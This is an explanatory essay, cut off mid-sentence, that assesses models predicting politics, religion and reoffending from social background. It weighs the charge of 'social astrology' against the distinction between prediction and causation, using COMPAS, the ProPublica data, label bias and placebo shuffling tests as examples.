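# Social astrology: judging models that predict politics, religion or reoffending from social background

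## The models, and why a critic calls them social astrology

Researchers, companies and public agencies build statistical models that make guesses about people from background facts such as age, income, schooling, neighbourhood and family. A model may guess a person's political party, religion or chance of being arrested again. Sublime, a professor at the Paris Institute of Digital Technologies, objects to much of this work. *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (Sublime, 2024) likens it to physiognomy and other discredited sciences, and calls one branch of it social astrology.

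In *Division Does Not Imply Predictability*, Kim and Zilinsky (2022) tried to predict Americans' politics from only five facts: age, gender, race, education and income. They used the American National Election Studies, a series of public opinion surveys, from 1952 to 2020. For each survey wave, they modelled whether respondents had voted Democratic or Republican for president and which of the two parties they identified with. They were testing an academic question, whether American social groups had really sorted themselves into political camps. If they had, Kim and Zilinsky reasoned, demographic facts should predict votes better in recent decades than in the 1950s.

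Hanemaaijer, Marie and Musumeci (2026), in *The fast and the studious?*, estimate which secondary-school students in the Netherlands fast during Ramadan, the month in which observant Muslims neither eat nor drink between sunrise and sunset. Because the national registers don't record fasting, they used a survey that asked 5,400 people with a Moroccan or Turkish background whether they fasted every day of Ramadan. They built models that predict the answer from facts such as age, gender, the parents' social and economic position, the make-up of the neighbourhood and the distance to the nearest mosque, then applied the models to students sitting the national exams. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2020), in *It's All in the Name*, instead predict religion in South Asia from the letters of a person's name, since Muslim names there derive mostly from Arabic, Persian and Turkish, and most others from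 Sanskrit or the Dravidian languages.

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product that the US company Northpointe, now called equivant, developed to rank people in the criminal justice system by their risk of offending again. Its output can affect whether someone waits for trial at home or in jail. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) compares the method to car insurance, where a young man with poor credit may count as high risk although he has never had an accident. Similarly, a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing under supervision can score medium or high for violence without ever having been arrested for a violent offence.

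### How such a model is made

The modeller starts from a table in which each row is a person and each column is a fact about them. The facts that go into the model are its features. The fact to be predicted is the label, such as the vote a respondent reported, their answer to the question about fasting, or a new arrest. People choose both the features and the label. For example, Kim and Zilinsky kept only respondents who had voted for one of the two big parties, so their model of the vote has no category for anyone else.

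Even the number of features can be in dispute. The US news organisation ProPublica said COMPAS scores came from 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. The questions don't cover race, but they include whether a parent ever went to jail or prison. When academic researchers also used the figure of 137, the company equivant objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of those items describe a person's needs and that the risk assessment uses only six inputs.

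Next comes training, in which a computer works out how much each feature should count. The simplest models just add things up. Northpointe's guide prints the recipe for the COMPAS violence scale, which in slightly tidied form reads:

violence risk = − w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocational and educational problems + w₅ × history of non-compliance

Each w is a weight, which Northpointe set according to how strongly the item was associated with new offences against persons in its study data. The minus signs mean that older people, and people first arrested later in life, score lower. ProPublica obtained the basics of the formula but not the specific calculations, which Northpointe called proprietary.

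Logistic regression, a standard method that Kim and Zilinsky and the Dutch study both use, converts this sum, z, into a probability with the function p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A sum of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a sum of about 0.5 gives 62%, and a large negative sum gives a probability close to zero. Training searches for the weights whose probabilities best fit the recorded labels. Hanemaaijer and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero, to keep the model from fitting chance patterns in a modest sample. Kim and Zilinsky also try random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree is a chain of splits (under 40 or over, degree or no degree) fitted to a random part of the data.

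A flexible model can fit its training data almost perfectly and still predict poorly for other people. Modellers therefore hold some people back as a test set. Kim and Zilinsky trained on 80% of their respondents and tested on the remaining 20%; the Dutch study held back 30%. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi split 115,180 Indian households into 70% for training, 15% for choosing between versions of the model and 15% for the final test. A model's out-of-sample accuracy is the share of correct predictions it makes for people who were not in the data used to build it. The five-fact model of American politics has an average out-of-sample accuracy of 63.9% for votes and 63.4% for party.

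A model's test score applies to new people only to the extent that they resemble the people in the data. According to Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019), the training data for one of the COMPAS scales, which concerns release before trial, came from a study of 2,831 felony defendants in Kent County, Michigan, all of whom had been released.

The finished model produces a score, and turning that score into a decision usually requires a threshold. Hanemaaijer and colleagues treat a student as a likely faster above a predicted probability of 0.62, which only the top quarter of students with a Turkish background exceed. Their results held when they varied the threshold. For COMPAS, Northpointe instead compares a person's raw score with those of a norm group of other offenders and reports the tenth into which it falls, from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 usually count as low, 5 to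 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. An 8 means that roughly 70% of the norm group scored lower, not that the person has an 80% chance of committing a new offence. According to the guide, even a low score need not indicate a low risk if the norm group consists of very violent people.

An example in the guide shows how much age can affect the risk score. A hypothetical man of 51, first arrested at 33, has arrests for assault, domestic violence and weapons that put him in the top tenth for history of violence, but his violence risk score is only 3. If he were 25 and first arrested at 16, his score would be 8.

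### Correlation, cause and three other terms

Two things correlate when knowing one helps in guessing the other. In 2017, Dutch students with a Moroccan background scored on average 0.48 standard deviations lower in the final exams than students without a background in a Muslim-majority country. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely grades spread around their average.) Family background and grades therefore correlate, and a model could use this to predict grades without explaining why they correlate.

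A causal effect is the difference an action or condition makes to an outcome, other things being equal. In 2018 and 2019, Ramadan overlapped with the Dutch exams for the first time in decades. Hanemaaijer and colleagues compared the change in likely fasters' grades with the change in other students' grades over the same years, and found that the overlap lowered the likely fasters' grades by 0.058 standard deviations. The 2017 gap is about eight times as large, and it existed before any of these exams fell in Ramadan, so fasting during exams cannot have produced it.

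The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same person if something had been different. Here, it is the grade that a student who fasted through the 2019 exams would have earned if Ramadan had come later. Nobody can observe that grade, but the comparison with earlier years and other students estimates it on average. Putting a younger age into the COMPAS formula is different because it shows how the score would change, but not what the man would have done.

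A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something a researcher could not or did not measure. The predicted probability of fasting is a proxy for fasting, and a new arrest is a proxy for a new crime.

The base rate is the share of a population that has the trait or outcome in question. In the Dutch survey, 82% of respondents with a Moroccan background fasted every day of Ramadan, compared with 52% of those with a Turkish background. Without any model, someone who guessed that everyone fasted daily would be right 82% of the time in the first group and 52% in the second. Guessing that all the Indian households are Hindu would be correct for 84% of them.

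### Sublime's definition

Sublime complains that the designers and users of machine learning mistake correlation for causation. To show what this leads to, he sorts recent work by the old pseudoscience it resembles.

Physiognomy claims to read mind and character from the outward form of the body, chiefly the face. Phrenology, a related practice from around 1800, claimed to read them from bumps on the skull. Lombrosianism, named after the nineteenth-century Italian physician Cesare Lombroso, holds that criminals are born criminal and can be identified by physical traits that are throwbacks to earlier stages of human evolution. Sublime considers distorted sociobiology the modern version of all three. It distorts findings from biology and genetics to predict intelligence, criminal leanings or sexual orientation from ethnic background, social group, genes, brain chemistry, or signals such as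 heartbeat and eye movements.

Social astrology, which Sublime calls "seemingly more innocuous", is the attempt to infer characteristics such as political orientation, sexual orientation or religion from similar features together with data on people's social backgrounds. He later adds that it piles on sociology and statistics where distorted sociobiology uses biology, "all the while carefully avoiding the issue of correlation versus causation". Researchers who infer religion from a neighbourhood but are open about what the correlation can support would meet the first part of this description but not the second.

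| Sublime's label | Main input | What people infer from it | Works he lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physiognomy | Faces | Character, sexual orientation, politics | Seven, nearly all on faces |
| Lombrosianism | Faces and other physical traits | Criminality | Four, one of them a review of models that predict reoffending |
| Distorted sociobiology | Ethnicity, genes, bodily signals | Intelligence, lying, criminal leanings | Two, on detecting deception and autism |
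| Social astrology | Social background, with some of the above | Politics, sexual orientation, religion | Eight, of which seven concern reoffending and one bias in health-care AI |

The last row fits its definition poorly, because none of its eight works deals with politics or religion. Seven are on reoffending. Among these, Berk, Sherman and colleagues forecast murder among Americans on probation and parole, and Howard and Dixon built a violence predictor for England and Wales. The others come from the Netherlands, Thailand and the United States. Sublime's table does include studies that predict political or sexual orientation, but they use photographs of faces, and he lists them as physiognomy.

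The boundaries between Sublime's categories are loose elsewhere too. He lists Travaini and colleagues' review of machine learning for predicting reoffending under Lombrosianism, although it covers much the same kind of model as the seven studies under social astrology. He cautions that being listed in the table does not make a work pseudoscience, since some entries are reviews or critiques. His definition of social astrology includes predicting politics and religion, while the examples he lists are about reoffending.

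### The Broward County data

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, calls ProPublica's data set of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, perhaps the most widely used in research on algorithmic fairness. ProPublica compiled it to investigate whether the scores were biased against black defendants. According to its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the journalists obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, because the county uses the score mainly to decide on release or detention, and matched them by name and date of birth to court, jail and prison records up to April 1, 2016. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and some municipal offences. They considered the two-year record complete for 7,214 people. When they checked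 400 random cases, they found wrong matches in 3.75% of them. Barenstein later found a more serious fault. People assessed after April 1, 2014 did not have a full two years of records, but ProPublica kept the 998 of them who had a new arrest and dropped the rest. Correcting this lowers the two-year rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. According to Criminal Justice Datasheets' *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*, other researchers nevertheless took up the data as a standard test bed, a practice that critics fault for ignoring the legal setting.

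A reviewer judging any of these models starts with what its makers claim for it. The reviewer then checks what outcome the data record and for whom, and after that how accurately the model predicts politics, religion or reoffending. Next, the reviewer examines what causes the correlations and what follows from acting on a prediction. Finally, the reviewer compares errors between groups, asks whether group membership unfairly influences the result, and decides whether anyone should use the model.

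## Deciding what the model is claimed to show

People can use the same model to support different claims, and evidence good enough for one may be useless for another. *Mapping of machine learning approaches for description, prediction, and causal inference* (Leist, Klee and colleagues, 2022) sorts the aims of social and health research into description, prediction, and the search for causes and ways to intervene. The table lists four claims because finding a cause is a different task from finding something that would change the outcome. Its example sentences are invented.

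| Claim | Reoffending | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| Description: how groups differ | A larger share of released people under 25 than of those over 45 have a new arrest within two years. | A larger share of graduates than of non-graduates voted Democratic. |
| Prediction: what this person will do or believes | This defendant has a 40% chance of a new arrest within two years. | This respondent voted Republican. |
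| Explanation: why | Young people reoffend more partly because fewer of them have steady work. | Graduates vote Democratic more partly because university changed their views. |
| Intervention: what would change it | Finding this defendant a job would lower his risk. | A visit from a canvasser would change this respondent's vote. |

A description needs a sample that resembles the population and a trait measured the same way for everyone in it. A prediction needs a test on people left out of the training data, and a comparison with what the base rate alone would give. A model that describes groups well may not predict individuals well. American social groups differ in how they vote, yet Kim and Zilinsky's model gets more than a third of individual votes wrong.

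An explanation of a correlation needs evidence against rival explanations, such as a common cause of the background trait and the outcome. The best evidence that an intervention works is a comparison between people who received it and similar people who did not, ideally with random assignment. Either claim can be true without the other. Age may help explain reoffending, but nobody can change a person's age. A curfew might prevent some burglaries, although people don't burgle because there is no curfew.

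Modelers don't always make clear which claim they are making. "Risk factor" can mean either a fact that helps in forecasting or a cause. "Age drives the score" describes a formula, while "age drives reoffending" describes people.

### Why a model's weights are a poor guide to causes

The features that count most in a model that predicts well may not be the ones that explain the outcome. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) gives a small example. Suppose an ordinary regression puts the weight of one feature at 1, give or take 0.001, and the weight of another at 4, give or take 10. The second estimate is so uncertain that using it would mostly add noise to predictions about new people. A modeller who cares only about prediction may therefore do better by setting that weight to zero, even though the feature could have a large effect.

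Many machine-learning methods make this trade automatically. They choose the function f that minimises

Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λR(f)

where the sum measures how badly the function fits the training data, R(f) is a penalty that grows with large weights or other complexity, and λ is the price of that complexity. The modeller picks the λ that gives the best predictions for people held out of the fitting. Kleinberg and colleagues point out the cost. A method tuned in this way for its predictions gives few useful guarantees about the individual weights.

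Feature rankings can also mislead. Leist and colleagues warn that decision trees tend to favour continuous features such as age, because a tree can split them at many points but can split a yes-or-no feature at only one. Age may therefore rank near the top for reasons that have little to do with how people age. *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning* (2020) argues more generally that models built for prediction are unreliable for understanding the underlying system and are sensitive to changes in it.

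### Sublime's argument

Sublime's case against social astrology comes down to four steps:

1. The models find correlations between features and labels.
2. Correlation does not imply causation.
3. Designers and users nevertheless treat the features as causes.
4. The results are therefore unsound.

Sublime accepts that the correlations are real and often hold for new data, although he thinks the datasets may be biased. Both sides also agree that correlation does not imply causation. His criticism therefore depends mostly on his claim that designers and users treat features as causes.

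Part of his support for it is that input variables are "de facto causal variables" for a model's decisions. This is true in the sense that changing an input can change the model's output. In the COMPAS formula, vocational problems carry a positive weight, so finding a man a job would probably lower his score. But the formula doesn't show whether a job would make him less violent, because a feature can affect the score without affecting the outcome it predicts.

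The difference is even clearer with names. In Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's model, the letters of a person's name determine which religion it predicts. Changing the letters would change the prediction but not the person's beliefs. If anything, religion influences the name, since religious parents choose names from their own tradition.

Sublime objects to this kind of reversal, using medical diagnosis as his example. He says that diseases cause symptoms and doctors use their knowledge of that mechanism to decide what to ask next, whereas a model computes the disease from all the symptoms at once, as though the symptoms determined it. He concedes that the model may sometimes catch a combination a doctor would have missed. However, most diagnosis by doctors also works back from symptoms to disease, and this doesn't imply that the symptoms cause the disease. The model does lack the doctor's knowledge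 of mechanism, which matters when a patient is unlike those in the training data, or when someone must choose a treatment.

The rest of the charge is about people and has to be checked case by case. It is plainly true of some. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (Andrews, Smart and Birhane, 2024) describes how Wang and Kosinski trained a model to tell gay from straight people in photographs from social media. It was right for 81% of the men and 71% of the women. In a preprint, Wang and Kosinski took this as strong support for a theory that hormones in the womb shape both faces and sexual orientation. The model turned out to rely most of all on head tilt and camera angle, and also on glasses, make-up and facial hair.

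*The Nooscope manifested* describes an older example involving social background. In 1896 the statistician Frederick Hoffman wrote a report for insurance companies on the correlation between being a black American and dying young. The correlation existed, but by itself it was no evidence that race caused the early deaths.

By contrast, Kim and Zilinsky asked only how well demographic facts predict a vote. Hanemaaijer and colleagues used their model only to identify people who were likely to fast, and estimated the effect of Ramadan separately.

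There is also some tension in Sublime's account. He accuses machine-learning researchers of reading causes into their models, but also of boasting that the models are "theory-free", which sounds like a refusal to talk about causes. A researcher can do both, by claiming to use no theory and then reporting a mechanism the data never established. Sublime replies that the choice of data and features already reflects judgement, and that seems right. Still, a researcher who claims only to forecast has not made the causal mistake.

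Even where someone has concluded that the results are unsound, that conclusion applies to only some of the claims. If the hormone theory is wrong, Wang and Kosinski's explanation fails, but their model did sort the test photographs with the accuracy they reported.

### The umbrella and the rain dance

Kleinberg and colleagues supply the main objection to Sublime, although they wrote nine years before him and for economists. In their example, a policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dances cause rain. Another policymaker, who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work, needs to know only how likely rain is, not what causes it.

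They put the distinction into a formula. Let X₀ be the decision, Y the outcome (here, rain) and π the payoff, meaning how well things turn out for the person deciding. Then

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct value of the decision, given the outcome Y. An umbrella is worth a lot in rain and nothing in sunshine, so estimating this term requires predicting Y. The factor ∂Y/∂X₀ is the decision's effect on the outcome, and estimating it requires causal evidence. Umbrellas don't affect the rain, so this factor is zero and prediction is enough. A rain dance is useful only if it brings rain, so its value depends entirely on the causal factor.

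Their real example is surgery. About 500,000 people a year on Medicare, the US public health insurance for the elderly, have a hip or knee replaced. The operation costs around $15,000 and recovery takes months, so it is futile for someone who will die soon afterwards. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on 65,395 patients, using 3,305 facts from their earlier insurance claims, and tested it on another 32,695. Overall, 4.2% of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery. Among the 1% whom the model ranked as most at risk, the figure was 43.5% according to their table. (Their text has 56%, but only the lower number fits their statement that this group accounts for a tenth of the futile operations.)

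They then simulated giving the operations of the riskiest 10% of patients to other eligible patients with a middling risk. This would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million, but it would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year. The calculation doesn't require knowing why a patient is likely to die. Frequent hospital visits, for example, may help predict death without causing it.

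The Dutch model of fasting is like the umbrella example. Guessing that a student fasts doesn't make the student fast, and the researchers didn't need to know whether living near a mosque makes people more observant.

Kleinberg and colleagues also treat bail as a prediction problem, because the judge's choice depends on the chance that the arrested person will commit a crime. Bail fits that description less well, because detention changes the outcome. Someone in jail can't burgle a house. That effect is obvious while detention lasts, so the main unknown is what the person would do if released. Detention may also have less obvious later effects, for example if someone loses a job because of a few weeks in jail, and a forecast of crime on release doesn't include them.

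The reply to the umbrella argument is that most decisions about people also change what happens to them. Courts order supervision or treatment, banks set the terms of loans, and campaigns send leaflets in the hope of moving votes. Even in the surgery example, Kleinberg and colleagues left out deaths in the first month because the operation itself might have caused them. They also had to check whether the riskiest patients might benefit most from a new joint, and found that signs of need, such as visits to a doctor for hip or knee pain, did not vary significantly with predicted risk. Without that check, a good forecast of death could still have led to the wrong choice of patients. The same worry applies to another use on their list, selecting the highest-risk young people for a special programme, because they may not be the ones it helps most.

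Andrews and colleagues call acting on a model's output "de facto causal interpretation". They imagine a bank whose model more often recommends refusing black applicants. They argue that by following it, the bank accepts that something about the applicants or their circumstances makes them less likely to repay, and dismisses the possibility that its own past refusals, or the different repayment rates it set for different groups, produced the pattern. The example is good because a bank that sets harsher terms may well cause some of the defaults it predicts. But the claim is too strong as a general rule, because people can act on a prediction without believing that the predictor causes the outcome, as when someone takes an umbrella because the barometer is falling.

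Whether the features cause the outcome is a separate question from whether the decision changes it. Sublime's argument is mostly about the features. The formula concerns only the decision and does not require age or income to cause anything. A probation service can give younger people extra supervision without a theory of why they reoffend more, but it needs evidence that supervision helps.

Defenders of prediction have since tried to provide such evidence. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, calculated the social return on using algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. In each case they found large benefits at no net cost to the government. They say this is a reason for more research and careful evaluation, but does not by itself mean governments should expand these uses.

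### Are the models like star signs?

Sublime's comparison with astrology can be tested, because researchers have studied star signs with much the same methods. Joshanloo (2024), in *The sun's position at birth is unrelated to subjective well‐being*, compared the zodiac signs of 12,791 people from the General Social Survey, a large survey of Americans, with eight measures of well-being, including depressive symptoms, self-rated health and unhappiness with one's marriage. The signs explained at most 0.3% of the variation in people's answers, and a random number from 1 to 12 did as well as the signs.

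A random number can "explain" some of the variance because twelve groups of people never have exactly the same average. If n people fall into twelve groups by chance, the groups will on average account for 11/(n − 1) of the variance, which is 0.09% with 12,791 people and 0.28% with 4,000. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, one of the eight measures, financial dissatisfaction, had a statistically significant but negligible link with star signs. Eight independent tests at the usual 5% level have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one statistically significant result even if no real links exist.

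The website Clearer Thinking studied traits closer to those at issue here. It tested whether sun signs predicted 37 facts about 308 people, including their political alignment, religiosity and number of criminal convictions, and found that they did not. With only about 26 people per sign, the study could have missed a small effect. Astrologers also objected that they read a person's whole chart, not just the sun sign. But Edwards, March and colleagues (2025) report in *Intelligence and Individual Differences in Astrological Belief* that psychologists have tested astrology and found no predictive validity.

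The comparison with astrology fails on predictive power. A model using five facts about an American's background predicts the right party in 63.9% of two-way votes, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This success is modest, but star signs don't predict votes nearly as well.

The comparison with astrology works better when a model is claimed to explain an outcome. *Is Your Career Determined by the Stars?* uses administrative records on a million people in Germany and finds that Capricorns, born around the turn of the year, earn slightly less on average than everyone else. It then compares people born within seven days of the dates on which one sign gives way to the next, who differ in sign but hardly at all in season of birth. Among them, the effect of sign on wages, education and managerial status is zero. Capricorns do earn slightly less, but their sign is not the reason. Someone who finds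 that people from a certain neighbourhood have more arrests, and concludes that the neighbourhood made them criminals, has inferred a cause from a difference in averages without testing it further, as an astrologer would by blaming Capricorns' lower wages on their sign.

A sign could predict something because people believe in it, even if the stars have no influence. In the Chinese zodiac, the Dragon is the luckiest sign. *Zodiac Sign, Education, and Wages of Immigrants from Chinese Societies in Germany*, a conference poster, suggests that Dragons might earn higher wages because of how their parents raise them and invest in them. A risk score's prediction could likewise come true partly because officials act on it.

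People may also respond to astrological and AI predictions in similar ways. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) found that people who considered astrological predictions about themselves believable were also more likely to believe predictions they thought came from AI, even after controlling for gullibility, trust in AI and several other traits. This is a reason for caution about how officials present a score, although it doesn't affect whether the score is accurate.

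### A placebo test with random numbers

Joshanloo's random number works like the sugar pill in a drug trial, and anyone with the data can run the same check on a model of politics, religion or reoffending:

1. Train the model as usual and record how well it does on the test set.
2. Shuffle the features among the people, so that each person gets somebody else's age, income, schooling and so on. Keep each set of facts together.
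3. Train and test the model again, and repeat the shuffle many times, say 999.
4. Count how often the shuffled data do at least as well as the real data.

If 20 of the 999 shuffles match or beat the real result, the chance of such a result from worthless features is about 21 in 1,000, counting the real result as one of the thousand. Shuffling the labels instead of the features also works. Samantaray, Fluhrer and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *From Astronomy to Astrology*, which they describe as a humorous exercise. They invented people with zodiac signs and overlapping personality traits, trained three kinds of model on them, and got about the same accuracy with real labels as with shuffled ones. Because they made up the data, the paper illustrates the method but provides no evidence about astrology.

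The test is especially useful when one answer is much more common than the others. Most of the households in Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's data are Hindu, so a model that learned nothing from names could still look accurate by always answering "Hindu". The test would reveal this, because the model would score just as well with shuffled names.

Shuffling a single feature, such as postcode, may hardly reduce accuracy if income and race carry much of the same information, so a small drop doesn't show that postcode is unrelated to the outcome. Also, with enough data, even a trivial correlation will pass the test. Among a million Germans, star signs might well predict wages better than random numbers do, although they have no effect on wages. Passing the test shows only that the features carry some information about the label, which is a low standard for a model that may help to keep someone in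 jail.

### The charge of pseudoscience

Andrews and colleagues made the charge of pseudoscience a few months before Sublime, mainly against models that predict character from faces. They accept that these models reach high accuracy and generalise to some extent. But they argue that all data about the world contain patterns, some of them created by how researchers collected the data, that many explanations fit any given pattern, and that science consists largely of ruling explanations out. Researchers who claimed to detect criminals from ID photographs with 89.5% accuracy published a few examples, in which the criminals wore black T-shirts and the others smiled and wore white collars. The researchers still took their accuracy as evidence that faces reveal criminality.

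Andrews and colleagues quote the ancient physician Galen, who objected that physiognomists reported what went together but left out the cause. They admit that observation alone has sometimes been enough, as it was for Newton, who could not experiment on the planets. They explain that the solar system is simple compared with a human life. They borrow this point from Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, an eighteenth-century critic of physiognomy, who noted that astronomers could predict an eclipse years ahead while nobody could say whether the sun would shine in two days. This is a strong argument against inferring causes from correlations in human behaviour, but a weaker one against forecasting, because even a rough forecast, such as one of the weather, can be useful.

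*Facial Analysis AI as Social Pseudotechnology* (Seppälä and Hirvonen, 2026) argues that a problematic face-reading product can be pseudotechnology even if it isn't pseudoscience. On their account, a product qualifies if nobody has good reason to think that it achieves its purpose better than chance by the principles it is supposed to work on. It also qualifies if it does achieve its purpose but nobody has good reason to think that the features its makers call crucial are responsible.

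The model in a later study of faces by Kosinski and colleagues seems to work for the wrong reason. Its predictions of political orientation correlated with people's actual orientation at 0.22, so they explained about 5% of the variance. The researchers suggested that biological development might link faces to politics. Andrews and colleagues think a simpler explanation is that liberals and conservatives tilted their heads differently.

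The definition is about faces, but it suits commercial risk scores better than "pseudoscience" does, because a court buys a tool rather than a theory. A score would meet the definition if it ranked people no better than chance, or if its seller credited its success to questions about attitudes when that success came from age and criminal record. A product could still be pseudoscientific, though, even if its seller promised only that it was useful. Luoma and Hirvonen argue in *Pseudoscience and the Claim of Practical Utility* that self-help and business theories can be pseudoscientific without claiming to be science, provided they exploit some association with it.

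Pardo-Guerra (2026), in *Machine Demons*, criticises predictive social science without using the word "astrology". When a model predicts incarceration from the characteristics of a neighbourhood, he writes, "The model describes a regularity; the interpretation imputes a force." He traces the habit of imputing a force to Adolphe Quételet, a nineteenth-century Belgian statistician who concluded from the steadiness of yearly crime figures that society itself "prepares the crime". Later in the same century, Lombroso attributed crime to inborn nature. Regularities in crime have thus lent support to opposite theories, which is a good reason not to rely on them to decide which theory is right.

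Pardo-Guerra also accepts that race, class and gender remain relevant predictors of how people's lives turn out, but he objects that such patterns explain nothing until someone connects them to a mechanism. He adds that classifying people can change them, so a category may shift as institutions use it, a difficulty that weather forecasters don't have. On this view the models are incomplete rather than bogus, and that seems the fairer verdict on most models of social background. The word "pseudoscience" fits a researcher who announces a cause after finding a correlation, or a seller whose product predicts no better with real data than with shuffled data, but not a whole class of models merely because their inputs are social.

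Each claim about COMPAS should be judged on the evidence for that claim. Northpointe's comparison with car insurance is a claim about prediction, and tests of the score's accuracy can show how well it predicts. A judge who takes a high score as proof of a violent character is offering an explanation, and a probation officer who treats the inputs as a list of things to fix is proposing an intervention. The score provides no evidence that the explanation is right or that the intervention would work.

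## Checking what was recorded as the outcome, and for whom

In the umbrella example, the forecaster predicts rain, which is what the person leaving for work wants to know about. Models of people rarely match the question so well. A judge wants to know whether a defendant will commit a crime or flee, but the data contain arrests and missed court dates. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, call this kind of gap a proxy-construct mismatch and note that institutions collect most of their data for administrative purposes. In health care, for example, billing records contain costs, so widely used tools predict patients' future costs even when the aim is to find those in greatest medical need.

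| What the user wants to know | What the label may record | How the two can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Will this person commit a crime? | Rearrest | Police miss many offenders and arrest some innocent people. |
| Will this person commit a crime? | Reconviction | Prosecutors also drop cases against guilty people. |
| Will this defendant flee? | A missed court date | People miss court because of work or transport. |
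| What are this person's politics? | A survey answer | Respondents may forget, conceal or simplify. |
| What are this person's politics? | Party registration | People may register just to vote in a party's primary. |
| What does this person believe? | A survey answer about practice | People may practise without believing, or the reverse. |
| What does this person believe? | A religion guessed from a name | Children inherit names from parents whose faith they may not share. |

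According to *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), flight and violent crime are two of the few dangers that US courts accept as reasons to jail someone before trial. But data on missed court dates generally don't distinguish people who fled from people who couldn't get time off work. A judge who reads a high risk of non-appearance as a high risk of flight may jail someone who needed only a text-message reminder or a lift to court.

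Labels for politics and religion are also often coarse. In Kim and Zilinsky's data, a reluctant Republican voter has the same label as an enthusiast. The Dutch survey asked whether people fasted every day of Ramadan, so someone who missed two days through illness may have the same label as someone who never fasts. If a researcher guesses voters' religion from their names and trains a second model on the guesses, that model will predict who has a Muslim-sounding name, even if its output is called religion. The guesses could still be the right label for a study of discrimination by employers who see only a name, because those employers also have to guess religion from it.

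### When police arrest at different rates

Suppose courts release 1,000 people in each of two neighbourhoods, and 30% of each group reoffend. The police arrest 60% of the reoffenders in the first neighbourhood and 30% in the second, and they arrest nobody else.

| | First neighbourhood | Second neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 300 | 300 |
| Reoffend, with an arrest | 180 | 90 |
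| Reoffend, with no arrest | 120 | 210 |
| Rearrest rate | 18% | 9% |

A model trained on rearrest will rate people in the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, even though people in both neighbourhoods offend at the same rate. Testing the model on held-out people won't reveal the mistake, because its forecasts of 18% and 9% will match test labels taken from the same police records. More data would make the two figures more precise but wouldn't correct the mistake.

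The calculation behind the table is

chance of rearrest = chance of reoffending × chance of arrest after reoffending

If the police arrested 45% of offenders in both places, the rearrest rate would be 13.5% in each, far below 30%, but the model would still rank the neighbourhoods correctly. The ranking goes wrong when the chance of arrest varies with the model's features. Deleting the postcode may not solve this, because the number of previous arrests also depends on where someone lives. If the police respond to the scores by sending more patrols to the first neighbourhood, later data will contain even more arrests there.

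Such differences also occur in real data. In Tennessee, police reports for 2007 to 2016 show an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis and 54% in and around Nashville. Researchers have also measured driving speeds from the movement of mobile phones and found that, even accounting for speed, police issued speeding tickets at different rates in different neighbourhoods.

### Why an extra feature can make predictions worse

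Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that adding a feature to a model can worsen its predictions of the outcome people care about when there is label bias, their term for a systematic error in the label. The extra feature generally still improves predictions of the recorded label. So it can be a mistake to include every available feature, as many modellers do on the theory that useless ones do no harm.

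To see why, suppose one person from each neighbourhood above has three previous arrests. On average, it takes five offences to collect three arrests in the first neighbourhood and ten in the second, so the second person has probably offended more and is more likely to offend again. Because people change, their future offending will probably differ by less than a factor of two, but the chance of arrest for each offence is twice as high in the first neighbourhood. The second person is therefore more likely to offend but less likely to be rearrested. A model that uses only past arrests gives both people the same score. Adding the neighbourhood gives the first person a higher score, even though the second is more likely to offend.

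Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the recorded label, X the features already in the model and Z the feature that someone proposes to add. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' rule is to leave Z out if, among people with the same X, it correlates with Y′ in one direction and with Y in the other, or doesn't correlate with Y at all. For a model that gives Z a fixed weight c, their main equation implies that adding Z changes the average squared error in predicting Y by

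c × [Cov(Y′, Z | X) − 2 Cov(Y, Z | X)]

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together, here averaged over people with the same X. If the label is perfect, Y′ equals Y and the change is negative, so the extra feature helps. If c is positive, the feature does harm whenever its covariance with the true outcome is less than half its covariance with the label. Opposite signs are therefore enough to justify leaving a feature out, but they aren't necessary. When the label differs from the truth only by random noise unrelated to the features, more information helps as usual.

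An appendix to the 2023 preprint by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues gives equations for a simplified world in which arrests depend on both behaviour and the intensity of policing. With the values from their simulation, and assuming that neighbourhood has no influence on behaviour, policing has a covariance of 0.31 with future arrests and −0.06 with future offending among people with the same past arrests. The second figure is negative because an arrest record is a collider, a common effect of offending and policing. Among people with equal records, those who live under heavier policing tend to have offended less.

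They then turned to 25,918 felony cases from a large US county between 2013 and 2019. One model used age and the number of previous arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. The data contained real rearrests but no record of who had really offended, so Zanger-Tishler and colleagues simulated offending by putting

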